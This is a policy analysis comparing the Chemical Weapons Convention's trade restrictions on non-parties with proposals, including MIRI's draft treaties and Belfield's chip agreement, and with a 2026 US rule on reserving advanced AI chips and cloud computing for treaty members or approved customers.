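Zanders and French counted 26 states and territories that had not signed the treaty as of May 1998. Of these, 23 have since joined. Egypt and North Korea have not, and Taiwan cannot. Many of the 23 are small islands, such as Tuvalu and Palau, with little chemical industry to protect. Zanders and French point out that membership was purely a cost for the government of São Tomé and Príncipe, which had no trade that the treaty would affect, yet the country joined in 2003.

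Libya, Syria, Angola and Myanmar had more to consider, and all four spent years under the Schedule 2 ban before they joined.

Libya joined the treaty in January 2004. The month before, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, it had announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. It wanted an end to American sanctions, which covered far more than scheduled chemicals. Economic pressure therefore probably helped bring Libya in, but it came from a much larger V than the treaty's own rules could provide. Libya also asked for a change to the treaty's annex so that it could convert a former weapons plant to civilian use, since the deadline for conversions had passed in 2003. The members agreed, and Spence reports that many of them argued that the old deadline discouraged other states with such plants from joining.

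Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, more than 13 years after the trade ban began. Three weeks earlier, a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined on the day that Russia and the United States announced a plan to remove its chemical weapons. The trade rules had not changed, so the threat of force explains the timing.

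In the 1990s, Angola's government told the OPCW's members that it would put off joining until a new government that included the opposition took office. Zanders and French add that any trade gains from membership could easily have been smaller than its costs. The civil war ended in 2002, and Angola joined in 2015. Myanmar signed in 1993, and the OPCW took part in a workshop there in 2004, but the country did not ratify until 2015, four years after its generals handed over to a nominally civilian government. Both countries joined years after a domestic obstacle ended, so its removal only partly explains the timing. The trade ban may have made joining somewhat more attractive throughout, but it cannot explain why they joined in 2015, since it was the same then as in 2000.

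### The states that stayed out

The four remaining non-parties are a harder test, because members now control almost all of the supply. With s close to 1, the joining rule reduces to V × (1 − r) > C. A government that weighs these costs and still stays out must value the lost trade at less than the cost of joining.

Egypt and Israel both have chemical industries and have lived with the trade ban for more than 26 years. For both countries, joining would mean a concession on national security, and Egypt still ties its position to Israel's nuclear weapons. The ban cuts off only a limited group of chemicals. North Korea already faces United Nations sanctions far broader than anything in the convention. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has been at war for much of the time since, has little chemical trade to lose.

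Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, written before the trade ban began, predicted that the "automatic economic penalties" would make it harder for states to build chemical arsenals or would compel them to give up their programmes. The ban has a poor record of compelling states. Being unable to buy Schedule 2 chemicals did not lead any of the states that most worried the treaty's members in the 1990s to join. A ban can still make weapons harder to build even if it never persuades a state to join.

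### The OPCW's recruitment campaign

In 2003 the OPCW's staff examined why more than 40 states had still not joined the treaty. According to Spence, most of the reasons they found were administrative. Small states lacked the money and officials to prepare for membership, or found the parliamentary work too difficult. Some African governments had more pressing concerns, such as AIDS, drought and debt. War and regional tension kept other states from joining.

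The members' first review conference asked for an action plan in May 2003, and the Executive Council adopted one on 24 October. It called for members to volunteer as contacts in each region, and for the staff to visit non-parties, hold workshops, help draft laws and set yearly targets for gaining new members. The OPCW also worked with the African Union and other regional bodies.

The treaty's membership rose from 154 in October 2003 to 167 in February 2005. Spence lists seven non-parties that OPCW staff visited: Belize, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Rwanda, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Four had joined by February 2005, and the other three joined later that year. The staff may well have chosen countries that were already interested, so the visits were probably not the only reason they joined. Libya also joined in this period, for its own reasons.

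Still, the campaign explains the timing of when states joined better than the ban does. Very few states joined in 2001 and 2002, when the OPCW lacked stable funding for this work and its staff did less of it. If a government's main difficulty is a shortage of lawyers and parliamentary time, a visiting official with a draft law might help, but losing access to a few chemicals it doesn't buy will not.

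The OPCW staff's 2003 paper recommended six kinds of action to bring in more states. The first five were forms of diplomacy and practical help, and the last included enforcing the restrictions on trade.

### The evidence for an effect

Rautenbach and Kumar, the two OPCW staff members, write that the treaty's trade measures have "effectively contributed" to preventing the spread of chemical weapons and to promoting universal adherence. They cite no evidence for this. As employees, they know the organisation's dealings with governments well, but they have an interest in presenting its rules as a success.

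Some evidence supports a modest version of the claim that trade restrictions brought states into the treaty. The American industry lobbied for ratification partly to avoid the restrictions, several African governments cited access to peaceful chemistry, and the North African states with the most trade at stake joined early. But this evidence doesn't include a comparison across many countries. If the trade ban mattered, states that traded more Schedule 2 chemicals should have joined sooner than similar states that traded less. A researcher would have to account for wealth, alliances and regional conflict, since rich states with large chemical industries also had more diplomats and had helped write the treaty. Cabinet papers or parliamentary debates from countries other than the United States would also help.

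The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, offers a rough comparison because it has no members-only trade rule. It had 151 members in November 2003, according to Spence, while the chemical treaty had 154 a month earlier. The chemical treaty had therefore gained about as many members in six and a half years as the biological treaty had in 28. The trade rules might explain some of that difference, but the chemical treaty also had a permanent organisation to recruit members, and it opened for signature after the Cold War. More than 180 states now belong to the biological treaty, so a weapons ban can come close to universal membership without any trade penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the biological treaty has no inspections, which makes it less demanding to join.

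### The Montreal Protocol

Barrett's favourite example of a successful treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations had joined it by 2009. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits the protocol's success to credible sanctions combined with well-designed compliance and enforcement.

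Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Members could still permit these imports from a non-party that had shown it was meeting the protocol's limits. The CWC has no such exception for Schedule 2 chemicals, so the ban applies even to a non-party that has no chemical weapons and opens its factories to visitors.

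V in the joining rule was much larger in the ozone case, because in the 1980s CFCs were used to cool food and buildings, make foam and clean electronics. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to non-parties shrank as more countries joined, until those still outside had little choice but to join too. This is the tipping point in Barrett's model.

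The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also had a purpose that the chemical treaty's lack. Without them, CFC makers could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their goods back to members, so production would have shifted abroad instead of falling. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that the trade rules prevented this. The rules protected members even before they led any other country to join, which gave members their own reason to enforce them.

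The same paper lists other conditions present at the time, namely an easily understood danger (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement, usable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded costs for most countries. Some influential states stood to gain from acting even if nobody else did, so they needed no trade penalty to join. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the protocol's success to equity, flexibility and accountability, which puts the emphasis on how fairly it treated its members.

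Money also mattered. In 1990, wealthy members agreed to a fund that would pay poorer members' costs of complying, and they offered to share technology. India had at first refused to join because it planned to make and use more CFCs. It joined in 1992, after the fund was agreed and the import ban had begun, and shortly before the export ban. India stood to lose trade if it stayed out and to get help with its costs if it joined, so its decision alone cannot show which mattered more.

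## How a members-only rule for advanced chips would work

No treaty in force reserves AI chips for its members, but several proposals would. They would withhold broadly the same things but differ on what a state must do to keep its supply, which might be to join the treaty, pass an inspection or satisfy the seller.

### From certified jurisdictions to a ban on ownership

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, for meeting agreed standards of AI oversight. States could then refuse to export specialised AI hardware to uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to import goods from them if the supply chain involved AI. A jurisdiction might have to apply both bans to keep its own certificate. An uncertified jurisdiction could gain or regain access by meeting the standards.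 The import ban would put some pressure even on a country that makes its own chips, since it would still need foreign customers.

The Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposed a year later also depends on certification by an international agency. Participating states would withhold the most advanced chipmaking equipment and large quantities of chips from non-compliant states, and would reassess any that later complied. The rule would cover few goods. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

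Withholding chips comes last in Belfield's plan, after three preparatory phases:

- Governments set up a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
- Sellers keep a record of who holds each chip, and the last recorded holder answers for any that go missing. Auditors check a random sample.
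- Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as a way to confirm their location.

Each of these phases would also strengthen the export controls that already exist, so governments could begin without having decided on a treaty.

The strictest proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Its researchers want states to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They have published two versions of a draft treaty. One is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

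Both versions prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. They also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared building under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000 and cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would cover a small company's server room but very few private individuals.

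Under Article I of both drafts, only members may "own or operate" AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. This goes further than the CWC's trade rules, which limit what members sell to non-parties but do not bar non-parties from keeping thiodiglycol they already have.

Article VI contains the trade rules. A new international body would have to authorise and track every sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The defaults depend on the goods and the buyer:

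| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; depends on the risk that the buyer diverts it or leaves the treaty | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |

A presumption of denial is slightly weaker than the CWC's ban on Schedule 2 sales, because the body could still make an exception.

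The last row of the table is very broad because the drafts define an advanced chip as one made with the 28-nanometre process, which dates from about 2011, or with anything newer. Nearly every recent smartphone contains such a chip, as do many cars. Read literally, the drafts would require international authorisation before a company in a member state could ship phones to a non-party. The CWC's members solved a similar problem involving ink only after their ban had begun, but an AI treaty would need its exemptions from the first day. Belfield's narrower list largely avoids the problem.

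The two MIRI drafts differ most over who decides. The organisation in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft is modelled on the OPCW. Every member has a vote in its conference, and its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially has only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree on every proactive decision, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions. Other states could join without having any say over who gets chips. According to the paper, neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a treaty, and an appendix sets out smaller steps towards it.

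A members-only rule does not require such a severe halt. States could attach the same export ban to a treaty that let AI development continue under a much higher cap on computing power, and withhold chips only from countries that refused it.

### Membership, certified compliance and the supplier's judgement

A rule on access needs a test of who qualifies. Under the CWC the test is membership, and under Belfield's plan it is certified compliance. Under national export controls, the supplying government judges each country for itself. These tests lead to different decisions about a member that cheats or a non-party that behaves well.

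| Test | A member that breaks the rules | A non-party that behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Keeps its supply unless the members act against it | Gets nothing |
| Certified compliance | Loses its supply when it loses its certificate | May qualify, if the treaty lets outsiders apply |
| Supplier's judgement | Loses its supply if the supplier chooses | Gets supplies if the supplier chooses |

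Membership is the easiest test to apply. An exporter in Rotterdam can look up whether India belongs to the CWC without judging India's conduct. But a member passes the test whatever its conduct. Syria used chemical weapons as a member. In 2021 the other members suspended its rights to vote and hold office, but it remained a State party, so the treaty's ban on Schedule 2 sales to non-parties did not apply to it. The members' conference did not recommend until November 2023, ten years after the Ghouta attack, that states stop supplying Syria with certain ingredients for chemical weapons and related equipment.

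The MIRI drafts start from membership but try to make penalties faster. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version gives a member accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the CWC. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres. These decisions need only a majority of the council, so a large power could be outvoted. The version by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block any penalty against itself. That makes both governments more likely to sign, but it also makes the treaty hardest to enforce against the two states with the most chips.

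Under either draft, a country gains little by following the rules without joining. Even if it ran no large training runs and allowed foreign visitors into its data centres, the presumption would still be against selling it advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol was more lenient towards non-parties that met its limits.

Certified compliance handles both cases better, at least on paper. A cheating member loses its certificate, and a state that meets the standard can earn one. Belfield's text does not make entirely clear whether an outsider could qualify. In one passage, he would restrict exports to states "not determined to be compliant" with the agency's safeguards, and a state might comply with those without joining the chip agreement. Elsewhere he describes states that sign a commitment and are then found compliant, and says that a state outside the agency could not accumulate many chips.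 He most likely means that a state must at least take part in the agency and its inspections. Accepting inspection is most of what the treaty would require, so an inspected outsider would differ little from a member.

An agency would have to decide which states comply. Refusing a certificate to a large buyer would deny its companies purchases worth billions of dollars, so governments would press the agency hard over every decision. It is also unclear what "compliant" would mean for a state with no frontier developers and no AI law. Such a state might have nothing to regulate, yet it could become the ideal place for a foreign company to build an unsupervised data centre. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and argues that states with rules of their own would not want to supply it.

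Existing American controls rely on the supplier's judgement, which can take account of information that no certificate records, such as intelligence about a particular buyer. But that judgement can change suddenly, and it gives other governments little incentive to tighten their AI rules. A government that tightens them has no assurance that it will be sold chips in return, and one that already gets chips as an ally has little reason to change its rules.

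The tests can be combined. Under the MIRI drafts, membership is nearly enough to buy chips but not to buy the equipment for making them. For equipment, the international body must also judge how likely the buyer is to pass it on or leave the treaty, and in the version by Scher and colleagues the United States and China must both approve the sale. The stated reason is that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. Without the extra conditions, a state could join, buy the equipment, build its own supply chain and then withdraw.

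### The three chemical restrictions applied to chips

The CWC has three restrictions: an outright ban for Schedule 1 chemicals, a delayed ban for Schedule 2 and a certificate requirement for Schedule 3. None of the proposals copies them, but each restriction could plausibly be applied to chips or chipmaking equipment.

An outright ban suits chipmaking equipment best, because there are very few buyers, a single sale has lasting consequences, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from one company, ASML. But a ban would harm civilian industry more than the ban on Schedule 1 chemicals, which hardly any civilian industry needs. The same machines make processors for phones and laptops, so a non-party with an existing chip industry would lose far more than its ability to make AI chips. If the Schedule 1 rule against retransfer also applied to these machines, nobody could lawfully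 resell one from member to member until it reached a state with weak controls.

A delayed ban would work less well for chips than for chemicals. A non-party could stockpile thiodiglycol during the CWC's three-year delay, but its factories would use it up, whereas it would still have any stockpiled chips when a chip ban began.

Belfield thinks stockpiling would not help much, because new generations of chips arrive so quickly that a state cut off from them cannot compete at the frontier. This is probably right about commercial competition, but a stockpile could still be dangerous. Suppose a non-party buys 100,000 H100s in each of the three years before a ban. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole stockpile can perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. It could repeat the training of GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ operations) in about two days and reach the limit in the MIRI drafts in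 under two and a half hours.

The stock of chips would also become more useful with time. According to Scher and colleagues, better software has cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If that continued for three years, the same chips could train a model that would have needed about 27 times as many operations at the start. The MIRI drafts try to stop this by restricting research as well as hardware, but the restriction would not bind a non-party. A grace period for chips would therefore have to be much shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, or include a cap on how many chips a non-party could buy.

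A non-party could buy chips if its government signed a certificate saying how they would be used. The government might promise that a hospital network would use 500 chips to read medical scans, that nobody would train a large model on them, and that they would stay at a named address. Like the Schedule 3 certificate, this would keep trade open in chips with large civilian markets, and exporting governments could refuse further sales if the buyer broke these promises.

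The assurance would be more reliable if the chip itself limited what the buyer could do. One feature Belfield describes would restrict how fast chips exchange data with each other. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while a chip answering users' questions can exchange data largely with the chips near it. A chip with a slow connection would therefore still serve the hospital but be nearly useless for large-scale training. Belfield suggests that exporters could sell such chips to states that would not be allowed to buy the normal kind. Chemical producers have no similar option, because phosgene that can be used to make plastics can also be used in a weapon.

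### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Using a chemical usually consumes it. Once a tonne of thiodiglycol has gone into ink, it cannot be made into mustard gas. But a chip can process insurance claims in the morning, help train a prohibited model in the afternoon, and keep switching between the two for years. A buyer's promise at the time of sale is therefore much weaker evidence of how a chip will be used than of how a chemical will be used. Even a sincere buyer may later be taken over, go bankrupt or get a new government.

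The MIRI drafts therefore rely on supervising how chips are used, through on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic. If the inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch it off. The limit of 16 H100s reflects the same worry about later use. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, running efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which their draft requires a training run to be reported, and two years to reach 10²⁴, which the draft prohibits. A state is allowed to leave groups of that size unmonitored because they are too slow to do much harm.

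Supervision is much easier to arrange in a member state than in a non-party, where an AI agency, like the OPCW, would have no general right to enter. An exporting state could make access for inspectors a condition of the sale. If the buyer later refused to admit them, the exporter could stop supplying chips but could not make the buyer return those already delivered.

A related problem is that a members-only rule on new sales would leave non-parties with the chips they already owned. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so these stocks would matter even if new production soon dwarfed them. They seem right, because ten thousand unmonitored H100s could still train a model like GPT-4, however many newer chips the members supervised.

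Article I reserves ownership for members, but law alone cannot extend that rule to old stocks held by non-parties. Under treaty law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a non-party that keeps its data centre breaks no promise. Members can withhold goods, impose sanctions or threaten to destroy the building, and the MIRI drafts contemplate all three. The drafts also describe freedom from such attacks as one of the benefits of joining. The CWC gives its members no comparable right to attack a non-party's chemical plants. The proposal is therefore no longer simply a trade rule on the model of the CWC, since a state that stayed out would risk an air strike.

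Members can also become non-parties. A state may leave the CWC on 90 days' notice, and nothing in the treaty makes it hand back chemicals it bought as a member. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires 12 months' notice. During that time the departing state must move its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment out of its territory, or disable them under supervision. The draft reports no known close precedent for this. It is also unclear why a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme, despite the sanctions that followed.

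The draft's notes mention stronger safeguards that the main text leaves out. Chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their permission, so a departing state's hardware would soon become useless. The United States and China could each install a switch that shut down the other's data centres, or both could place important hardware in third countries. These measures would solve the problem of stocks better than any certificate. But buyers would have to run their hospitals and banks on machines that a foreign government could turn off, and many states might prefer inferior chips without a switch.

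Chip features able to withstand a determined state are not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and say that more than a year later they knew of no significant progress. Until such features exist, they see no substitute for gathering the chips into known buildings.

In some respects chips are easier to control than chemicals, because each chip can have a serial number and a registry can track it from the factory to the scrapyard. The OPCW can compare only yearly tonnages of chemicals, and the figures for most of the larger trades don't match. Under the MIRI drafts, members would report each planned shipment of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and let inspectors watch it. They would also update a register of their large groups of chips every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their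 destruction, so members could not account for missing chips just by claiming they had broken.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. According to Scher and colleagues, the size and power supply of a site with 100,000 H100s reveal it, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. But a few dozen chips cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time, whereas a single room in a chemical plant can hold a militarily useful quantity of nerve agent. This advantage over chemical weapons control shrinks as software improves and training needs fewer chips.

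Lists of chips go out of date faster than lists of chemicals. So do limits on training, because better software may make a previously harmless run dangerous. The MIRI drafts therefore let the head of the technical staff change the limits on training and on groups of chips immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The OPCW's director-general has no such power over the schedules of chemicals.

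### Taiwan

Taiwan could not join an AI treaty run through the United Nations system, just as it cannot join the CWC, yet the members would depend on its chips. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and they think only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

The CWC's trade rule overlooks places that cannot join the treaty. Since April 2000, American companies have been unable to sell undiluted thiodiglycol to dye makers in Egypt or Taiwan. Egypt could end the ban by joining, but Taiwan is not able to join, so the ban restricts Taiwan's trade without creating any incentive.

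Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, probably the more valuable part, continued. Manufacturers of solar cells and some chips, for example, use phosphorus oxychloride, a Schedule 3 chemical, to add phosphorus to silicon. American exporters may sell it to Taiwan with a certificate from Taiwan's government. The United States accepts these certificates even though it does not formally recognise that government, but the Schedule 2 ban still applies to Taiwan.

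The Schedule 2 ban covers imports from non-parties as well as exports to them. If an AI treaty copied it and Taiwan were not a party, Nvidia could not import the processors that TSMC makes for it.

The MIRI drafts do not explicitly ban buying from non-parties, but they would restrict what Taiwan could buy. Their presumption against selling chipmaking equipment covers non-party states and any "entities outside a Party State", which would include TSMC, so ASML could not count on permission to ship it a new machine. Taiwan would have no treaty obligation to refuse customers in other non-parties, so it could lawfully supply the states that members were trying to cut off.

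Both drafts offer the same solution, modeled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan has said it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it lets the agency's inspectors into its nuclear sites. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft suggests that Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by the AI treaty and open its chip plants to inspection.

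The nuclear inspections in Taiwan are a real precedent, though not quite the one the draft describes. The government in Taipei signed the nuclear treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, which it lost in 1971. The draft's notes are wrong to say that Taiwan adheres to the treaty without having signed it. The inspections therefore preserved commitments that Taipei had made when it could still make them as a recognised state. For AI, there would be no such earlier commitment to preserve.

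The nuclear arrangement was also simpler. Taiwan bought nuclear fuel and reactors, mostly from the United States, its main protector, and inspectors only had to confirm that nobody was diverting material to weapons. Under an AI treaty, Taiwan would be a seller, and it would need the right to keep buying chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan and selling processors to American companies. It would also have to refuse non-parties on the same terms as members do. Inspections alone would not create these rights and duties. The drafts' trade article covers only members and non-parties, so it would need a clause treating Taiwan as a member for trade.

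China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, would have to accept that clause. Its position is especially strong in the version by Scher and colleagues, because sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, need the agreement of both council members. If the clause treated Taiwan like a member, China could block the sale of each new machine to TSMC. If Taiwan remained a non-party, those sales would be denied by default. The United States would be unlikely to sign a treaty that gave Beijing this power over the factories that the US AI industry depends on, so the two governments would probably need a separate understanding on Taiwan before they could agree on anything else.

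Taiwan poses less difficulty for Belfield's proposal, because he expects an agreement among the United States and its allies, with China probably outside. He counts Taiwan among the five places whose cooperation matters most and notes that it already cooperates with American export controls. Officials can coordinate licences with Taipei without a treaty and without settling whether Taiwan is a state. The drawback is that an agreement on these terms leaves out the country with the second-largest AI industry.

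The World Trade Organization is another possible model, though neither Belfield nor the MIRI drafts use it. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China, and both have been members since. That formula suits a rule about trade, because a customs territory can license exports and check shipments whether or not other governments recognize it as a state. It would suit the rest of an AI treaty less well, because a ban on training large models and a duty to admit inspectors are security matters, and China has been far less willing to let Taiwan act for itself on security.

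## How the rule would reach cloud computing and AI models

A ban on chip shipments would still let a company in a non-party rent chips in a member state and download the trained model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, would be a one-terabyte file. Downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection would take a little over two hours.

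Under the American controls, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they seem to have rented them in neighbouring countries. As the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China as well, though companies had less reason to break the law while renting seemed legal.

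The gap came from how BIS read its rules. In 2009 the agency advised that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Supplying computing capacity would not be an export under the OPCW's definition either, because that definition requires a physical movement.

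### Three ways to decide who may rent

A treaty could restrict chip rentals according to where the data centre is, where the customer or its parent company is based, or the nationality of the people who use the chips.

The location of the data centre is the easiest thing to check, and the CWC in effect uses a location test. A company from Egypt, which is not a member, could open a dye works in Germany and buy thiodiglycol there, because the chemical would never leave a member state. The German authorities could visit the works, and only the dye would be shipped to Egypt. But a company that rented chips in a member state could take home the trained model, which is what the treaty's members are worried about.

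A test based on the customer must specify which company in a corporate group it applies to. Anyone can register a subsidiary in a member state within days, so a serious test would apply to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

American export law already uses individuals' nationality to control access to technology. Showing restricted designs to a foreign engineer inside the United States counts as an export to the engineer's country. Employers can manage this because they hire a limited number of engineers and see their identity papers.

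Suppose a company in a non-party state owns a subsidiary in Ireland, and the subsidiary rents 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Finland. Ireland and Finland are both members. The subsidiary has 40 engineers in Dublin, 30 of them Irish and 10 from the non-party state, and it will send the model they train to its parent.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | Allowed | Finland is a member |
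| Where the customer is registered | Allowed | The subsidiary is an Irish company |
| Where its ultimate parent is based | Refused | The parent is in a non-party |
| Nationality of the users | Allowed for 30 engineers, refused for 10 | Only the 30 are nationals of a member |

Only the parent test stops the non-party's company from getting its model. Under the nationality test, the subsidiary could replace ten engineers and continue its work. That test would also shut out a citizen of the non-party who has worked for an Irish hospital for 20 years and whose work has nothing to do with that state.

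The parent test can be evaded too. The parent could sell 60% of the subsidiary to a friendly investor in a member state, or pay an independent Irish firm to rent the chips, train the model and hand it over. A treaty would therefore have to cover companies that an outsider controls without owning, and companies that act on an outsider's behalf, although both relationships are much harder to prove than a company's address.

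The purpose of the restriction depends on whether members also supervise computing directly. If they inspect their data centres and cap training runs whoever the customer is, the 2,000 chips in Finland are already supervised, and refusing the Irish subsidiary adds little safety. Letting outsiders rent might be safer, since the work would take place in monitored buildings rather than in a data centre at home. The main reason to refuse would then be to give the non-party a motive to join. Without such inspections, members would also have to rely on the parent test for safety.

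### The American rule of November 2026

The United States now applies a parent test to the large-scale rental of computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. It has bound companies since 19 November, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI.

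The rule targets companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of countries under an arms embargo. These are called restricted companies here. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and South Sudan. The rule is not tied to a treaty, but a members-only rule could work the same way, with countries outside the treaty replacing those on the list.

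Under the new control, exporters of advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the goods to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. It applies to data centres in every foreign country, including close allies, and none of the usual licence exceptions is available. BIS decides each application case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of refusal for direct sales to restricted companies.

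BIS's control applies to the hardware, not the rental service. Shipping the chips requires a licence, as does later changing how they are used, and the rental contract matters as evidence of what the chips are for. This brings the rule closer to BIS's ordinary powers over exports, but its text does not cover renting chips in the United States because, as the National Law Review article points out, chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company's subsidiary could therefore rent the same 2,000 chips in Virginia from a supplier with no licence, although a supplier in Finland would need one.

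A treaty could avoid this gap. Each member would pass laws governing the data centres on its own territory, as CWC members do for their chemical plants, and could regulate the rental of computing power directly.

Rental for a "commercial recommender system" is exempt, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption covers software that only ranks or suggests products and content, as on shopping sites and social media, and excludes systems that generate new text or images. Katten warns that the rule is inconsistent on this point, because its preamble gives data centres serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

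### How much computing 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit of 12 million. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, they would cost about $24 million. According to the National Law Review article, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s would reach the limit, as would four of the 72-chip cabinets in which Nvidia sells B300s.

The draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set the corresponding threshold at 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP. The American threshold is about 47 times higher. The drafts' threshold determines which chips would be monitored, whoever uses them, while the American one only determines when supplying certain foreign customers requires a licence. It does not apply to a data centre with 100,000 chips and no restricted customers.

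Still, 12 million TPP is a lot of computing by the draft treaties' standards. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 757 H100s together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. They would need a little over two years to repeat the training of GPT-4, but only about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the drafts prohibit a training run. A treaty with that cap could not simply adopt the American threshold for renting.

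A threshold based on the number of chips also doesn't account for how long a customer uses them. A treaty would have to limit a customer to about 79 H100s to keep it below 10²⁴ operations over a year. A limit on total use, of about 700,000 chip-hours, would match the cap more directly, and cloud providers already bill by the hour. This limit would have to fall as software improved.

Splitting an order between sites does not avoid the American limit if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning they share work and resources over a network as a single system. Splitting it between unconnected sites does seem to avoid the limit. For example, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily use all 7,000 chips for one training run, because connecting the sites would probably make them linked, but it could run finished models on them.

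Lawyers also describe the threshold differently. The National Law Review article applies it to the access a data centre gives to restricted "companies", which suggests adding up the access of all of them, while Katten applies it to each company separately. A data centre with ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would need a licensed supplier on the first reading but not on the second.

The Irish case shows how these provisions work together. Suppose the ultimate parent company is Chinese and the supplier knows how the data centre will use the chips.

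| Arrangement | Licence needed under the new control? |
|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s in Finland | Yes (31.7 million TPP) |
| 700 H100s in Finland | No (11.1 million TPP), if the data centre has no other restricted customers |
| 400 in Finland and 400 at a linked site in Sweden | Yes (12.7 million TPP together) |
| 2,000 in Virginia | No |
| An independent Irish firm rents 2,000 in Finland and trains the model for the Chinese company | Yes |
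| 2,000 in Finland, but the parent is Egyptian | No, because Egypt is not on the list |

An older control might still apply to the second arrangement. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS now says that this requirement has always covered chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing. If the Irish subsidiary rented 700 of a site's 1,000 chips, it would meet that test whatever the TPP.

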